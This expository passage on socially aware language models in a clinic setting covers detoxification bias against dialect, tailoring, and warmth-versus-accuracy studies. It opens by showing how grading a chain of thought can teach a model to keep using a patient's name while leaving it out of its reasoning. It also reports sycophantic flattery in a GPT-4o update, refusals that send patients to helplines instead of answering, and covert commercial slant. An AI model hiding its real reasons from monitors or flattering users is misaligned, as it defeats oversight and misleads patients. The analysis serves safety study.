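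The message to Lan Nguyen was worded simply because of her name. Suppose the message is the same in every run, but the chain of thought gives her Vietnamese-looking name as the reason for the simple words in 80 per cent of runs, and the medical topic in the other 20 per cent. Now suppose a grader sees the chain of thought and the score is two points lower when the reason given is her name. By the formula for preference training with $\beta=1$, the odds of that reason appearing are divided by $e^2$ and fall from 4 to about 0.54. It then appears in 35 per cent of runs, or in only 7 per cent with $\beta=0.5$. The patient still gets the same message, but the staff are much less likely to find out why it is worded simply.

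The penalty might instead teach the model to ignore the name, as the developer intended. A grader that checks only whether the chain mentions the name can't distinguish this from the model still using the name without saying so. The risk of concealment is greatest when another part of the training rewards the behaviour itself. If raters happen to prefer simple messages for patients with foreign names, the model gets the highest total reward by continuing to write them without mentioning the name in its chain.

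For this reason, OpenAI says that it does not show the chain of thought to its automated graders, so training does not directly reward the chain for looking good. Training can still put indirect pressure on the chain. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to leave something out of its answers may also lead it to leave that out of its reasoning. This arrangement also does not reward the chain for being complete.

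Probes have the same weakness. If a developer trains a model until a probe no longer detects a patient's background, the model may still use that information in a form the probe can't detect. This is less of a problem for models such as Steerling, because changing a concept score also changes the prediction, unless another part of the model offsets the change.

A clinic that fine-tunes its own model can follow OpenAI's practice of grading the messages but not the reasoning. It then gives up control over what the reasoning contains. The chain of thought might mention the surgeon's illness, so the clinic would have to hide the reasoning from patients.

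## Where social awareness conflicts with control and with openness

Hiding the model's reasoning protects the surgeon's privacy but keeps patients from seeing why they got a particular message. Control can also work against patients, because many control methods optimize text for a score. If that score is unfair to some readers, stronger control makes the text less fair to them.

### How toxicity scores penalise dialect

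Detoxification makes a model less likely to produce insults, slurs and threats. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium. They continued its training on harmless comments, guided it with Plug and Play and with GeDi, and filtered its output by generating ten drafts and keeping the least toxic one. All four methods relied on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

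Toxicity labels can mislead a classifier in two ways. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. People also aim a lot of abuse at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in comments that really are toxic. In both cases the classifier learns to treat harmless words as evidence of toxicity.

Suppose 10 per cent of comments are toxic in both standard English and dialect, but raters also label 20 per cent of the harmless dialect comments as toxic. The labelled rate for dialect is then 28 per cent. A classifier with nothing else to go on gives dialect wording a 0.72 chance of being harmless and standard wording a 0.90 chance. With guided decoding at strength $s$, the probability of dialect relative to standard wording is multiplied by

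$$\left(\frac{0.72}{0.90}\right)^{s}=0.8^{s}$$

If the model would otherwise use dialect half the time, that share falls to 44 per cent at strength 1, 10 per cent at strength 10, and about 0.1 per cent at strength 30, GeDi's default.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. Plug and Play raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in standard English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on dialect tweets as on standard English versions of the same tweets. As GeDi's strength increased, the ratio rose to almost 400.

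Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of ordinary GPT-2. The detoxified models' text was less toxic but usually worse, and its quality fell more for tweets in dialect. People preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often when the tweet was in dialect. In a clinic, a patient who writes in dialect could get a reply that doesn't answer her question, or a gay man who asks about HIV tests could get an evasive one.

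Better labels would help where raters misjudge dialect, but many of the abusive comments that mention Muslims are already labeled correctly. In those cases, the developer needs more harmless text about the same groups, or a classifier that takes better account of context. Xu and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for training accurate models on biased data were still far from perfect.

GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, so a ratio of 400 is weak evidence of how large the effect would be today. But the error comes from the scorer, so it can recur with any language model that a developer controls with a similar scorer. A reward model can learn the same error if its raters find dialect rude. The biased toxicity filters that Ziems and colleagues described in May 2026 suggest that the problem persists. A clinic that uses a toxicity or politeness score to reject drafts should therefore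 run its dialect comparison on the scorer as well as on the assistant.

### How tailoring exaggerates group differences

Xu and colleagues warn that other kinds of control carry similar risks. For example, controlling sentiment with a biased scorer can change which races a text mentions. Even an accurate scorer can cause problems when a clinic deliberately adapts its messages to a group.

Suppose a clinic writes equally often to patients over and under 70, and has used plain wording in 60 per cent of its letters to the older group and 40 per cent of those to the younger. It now wants its assistant to write "for patients over 70" and uses a classifier that estimates whether a letter was meant for an older reader. A plain letter scores 0.6 and any other letter 0.4. With the whole-text formula for control strength, the odds of plain wording are $1.5^{s}$:

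| Strength | Older patients who get plain wording | Older patients who get the style they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tailoring) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 88% | 58% |
| No upper limit | 100% | 60% |

The last column assumes that 60 per cent of older patients prefer plain wording and that the assistant knows only their age. At strength 1, the assistant reproduces the difference in the clinic's past letters. At higher strengths it exaggerates the difference, because a letter scores well if it is recognisably written for an old person, whether or not it suits the recipient.

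The exaggeration also raises the share of patients who get their preferred style, from 52 per cent to 60 per cent once the assistant treats everyone over 70 alike. A developer who maximised average satisfaction would therefore produce the stereotype even if the scorer had no prejudice, and the 40 per cent who dislike plain wording would never get the style they want.

Past letters are also a poor record of what patients want. They show how staff wrote to older people, which may reflect the staff's own assumptions, and a model that imitates the letters will repeat any condescension in them.

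Tailoring does more harm when it changes the content as well as the style. TalkTuner's shorter holiday plan for a user with supposedly low status was one such failure. A clinic's assistant would fail in the same way if it told younger patients about two treatments and older ones about only one. The clinic can guard against this by deciding which facts and options to include before the assistant chooses the wording, then checking that every group's messages contain all of them.

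### An update that pleased users too much

A system that adapts to individuals instead of groups can still serve them badly, because what pleases people may not be good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

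The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. For example, an honest answer might score 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is accuracy plus $w$ times approval, the honest answer wins as long as

$$1.0+0.4w>0.6+0.9w$$

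which means that $w$ must be below 0.8. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the reward still counts accuracy and every rating is sincere.

Timing makes this worse, because a rating records only the user's first reaction. A patient may give a thumbs up when the assistant tells her that she can probably skip her physiotherapy, then regret skipping it a month later when her knee is stiff. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

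### Training models to be warmer

The GPT-4o update changed many things at once, so it can't show whether a warm tone by itself makes a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style while keeping its content. Their instructions, printed in an earlier version of the study (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*), were to write text that might come from the user's closest friend, with reassurance, validation of feelings and an inclusive "we".

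The researchers fine-tuned five models, from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies. They gave the original and the warm models the same questions with known answers, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rate was.

| Question | Increase in errors |
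|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| All four, nothing added | 7.4 |
| With a sentence expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| With a sentence expressing admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| With a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| With a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 in its main analysis. The underlying statistical model implies that warmth multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.53. If that factor held for a clinic's assistant, an error rate of 5 per cent would rise to about 7.5 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to about 28 per cent.

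*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, reports that most models correctly reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model trained to be warm instead called coughing "an interesting response" and began to explain how it might help.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smallest model, which dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on a cold version of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged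 from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations did not cause the errors by itself.

Asking for warmth in the prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. A clinic that rents its model could therefore face the same problem even if it does no training itself.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They argue that fine-tuning a model on long chats lowers its scores on short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on them, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The first number in each cell is the change in score, in percentage points, after training on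 the original replies, and the second is after training on the warm ones.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

Over the first three rows, the average loss was 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so the warm rewriting did not increase these models' loss on factual questions.

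This doesn't refute the earlier study, because the two comparisons used different models and data. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on much larger models, with about a tenth as many conversations, and larger models may lose less when they train on unfamiliar text. The tone-free control also used ChatGPT's original replies, while GPT-4o had rewritten the cold ones. Fine-tuning may damage small models generally, while warmth damages large ones in a more specific way.

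Fine-tuning can't explain some of the losses in the new study. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, its general knowledge score fell from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. A prompt that asked for warmth only when the user was emotional avoided this loss. The effect also depended on the model and the task. The same warm prompt raised Llama's school mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent, possibly because the detailed instructions helped the model to reason, but halved its medical reasoning score from 43.4 to 21.7 per cent.

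In another experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. When the replies in these examples were warm, scores on the three kinds of factual question barely changed, but honesty under pressure fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. This test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when someone pushes it to. When the tone of the replies suited each subject, such as a firm tone for mistaken beliefs, honesty fell by 8 points, rose by 20 and fell by 6. The honesty test has only 125 questions and the experiment had no tone-free control, so the result is weaker evidence against warmth than it looks, though it does favour matching the tone to the task over being warm everywhere.

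The patient's own feelings can also affect an answer. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary questions. The untuned Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering. But emotional remarks also made all six models they tested more honest under pressure. In a clinic, a frightened patient who asks whether she can take her usual tablets before surgery might get a helpline number and no answer.

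Researchers also disagree about whether warmth weakens a model's defences against misuse. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect, but Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful output. They suspect that the cause may be how developers construct the training data. Their alternative data pairs disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, so that warmth doesn't appear only alongside friendly requests.

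### Sycophancy and coldness in current models

Most of this research used models that are small or now outdated. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in September 2026. A language model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, and another model judged the replies. The judge scored sycophancy separately from how well the assistant responded to the person, so the assistant could acknowledge a feeling without losing marks for sycophancy.

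With an ordinary prompt, the models' sycophancy rates ranged from 26.2 to 64.4 per cent across the 390 scenarios designed to test for it. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it failed to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices in 26.4 per cent of the 110 scenarios that tested for that, while the other seven models failed in at most 5.5 per cent. The researchers then tried one prompt that put accuracy first and another that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives failure rates for two of the models.

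| Model | Prompt | Sycophantic (%) | Failed to respond properly to the person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Both goals | 24.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Both goals | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

A patient due for surgery might write that she is scared, that she feels faint when she doesn't eat, and that her cousin had breakfast before the same operation. A sycophantic assistant says that a light breakfast should be fine. An assistant told only to be accurate repeats the fasting rule and ignores her fear. A good reply says that it makes sense to be nervous, that she still must not eat, and that she should phone the ward about feeling faint.

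The prompt that combines both goals shows that much of the conflict comes from asking for only one of them. Some conflict remains, because the accuracy prompt still led to less sycophancy than the combined prompt in all four models on which the researchers compared them. The researchers also tuned the combined prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so a clinic that copies it shouldn't expect the same improvement.

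The failure rates overstate how often these models give in during ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of every scenario and, where they could, kept one on which a DeepSeek model had failed. The judge's agreement with people on new conversations was also only moderate, at 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for the response to the person, where 1 is perfect. The comparison between prompts is more reliable, since every prompt was tested on the same scenarios and scored by the same judge.

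About 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply, so a clinic that tests only how its assistant answers a single message would miss nearly all of them.

### Who the influence serves

An assistant that never gives in to its users isn't necessarily acting in their interest, because someone else may have chosen the position it holds. The methods that keep an assistant from telling patients they can eat breakfast before surgery could also make it keep recommending the clinic's most profitable treatment.

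Fisher's finding that partisan models can influence people's opinions and decisions comes from two tasks. People from both sides of American politics talked to a chatbot with their own political leaning, one with the opposite leaning, or a control. In one task they gave opinions on political topics. In the other they divided a public budget among four branches, two that liberals tend to favour and two that conservatives tend to favour, and could revise the division after the conversation.

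The control chatbot matters because people may change their minds just from thinking about a question again. If people moved 5 points of the budget towards education after talking to a liberal chatbot, and 2 points after talking to the control, only 3 points would be due to the slant. Fisher also counted how often each chatbot used particular persuasion techniques and ways of framing the issue. These counts can suggest how the influence works, but a technique that appears often isn't necessarily the one that persuades people.

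Participants divided an imaginary budget, which is different from voting or agreeing to an operation, so the experiment doesn't establish how far an assistant could sway people when their own health or money is at stake. But it does give deployers reason to consider that a slant may affect users' decisions as well as the tone of the answers.

Users have little chance of noticing a subtle slant. A clinic that also sells private surgery could set its assistant to mention the surgery in 60 per cent of conversations about waiting times instead of 50. Each message could be accurate and polite, and no patient could tell from her own conversation that anything had changed. An auditor could detect the change by comparing the assistant with a version that lacks the instruction. With 400 conversations from each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points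 would be clear.

The clinic can't avoid all influence, since no reply is neutral by every standard, and some influence is part of its job, such as persuading patients not to eat before surgery. One reasonable test is whether the clinic would be willing to tell the patient about the instruction. Explaining that it reminds patients to fast because food in the stomach is dangerous under anaesthetic makes the advice more convincing, but most patients would discount a suggestion of private surgery if they were told that the clinic mentions it more often because it earns more from it.

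Publishing the assistant's instructions would help patients and auditors apply this test, but it would reveal only what the clinic wrote. The developer's training can also introduce a slant that the clinic may not know about.

### Showing people what the model infers about them

Disclosing the model's instructions reveals something about the clinic, but its inferences are about the patient. A panel like TalkTuner's lets users correct a wrong guess about themselves, but only by displaying in words a guess that would otherwise have stayed in the model's activations.

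For rare and sensitive traits, most such guesses would be wrong even if the probe were good. Suppose 2 per cent of patients have a history of addiction, and a probe detects 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The chance that a flagged patient really has such a history is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.95}{0.02\times0.95+0.98\times0.05}\approx0.28$$

Nearly three in four patients shown "history of addiction" would have no such history, and some would reasonably feel insulted. The others might be alarmed that the assistant had inferred it, or that a relative who shares the phone could read it. In either case, the clinic would hold a written record of a medical guess nobody asked for.

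Correcting a guess also has a drawback. A patient who changes "low education" to "high", or "straight" to "gay", gets better messages but tells the clinic something she may have preferred to keep to herself. If she doesn't correct the mistake, the assistant continues to act on it.

The clinic could show patients how it has adapted its messages instead of the trait it inferred. A line such as "We are using short sentences and no medical terms. Change this?" lets Lan Nguyen choose her style without seeing a guess about her background or revealing anything about it. But it hides the reason for the simple wording. She could fix her own messages and never learn that her name had caused the problem, and the next patient with a Vietnamese name would have to fix hers too.

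Staff or an outside auditor can look for that cause without exposing a real patient by running the name and dialect comparisons with invented patients. If they have access to the model's activations, they can also read what it infers about these invented patients. Real patients would see only the settings for their own messages, and the clinic could publish the audit's findings on the assistant as a whole.

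An audit that uses invented patients can't catch every wrong inference about real ones, so patients also need a way to ask what the assistant has inferred about them. If the clinic shows these inferences only on request, and only to the patient they describe, patients who want to check them can do so, and the others don't have to read guesses about their own health, money or sexuality.
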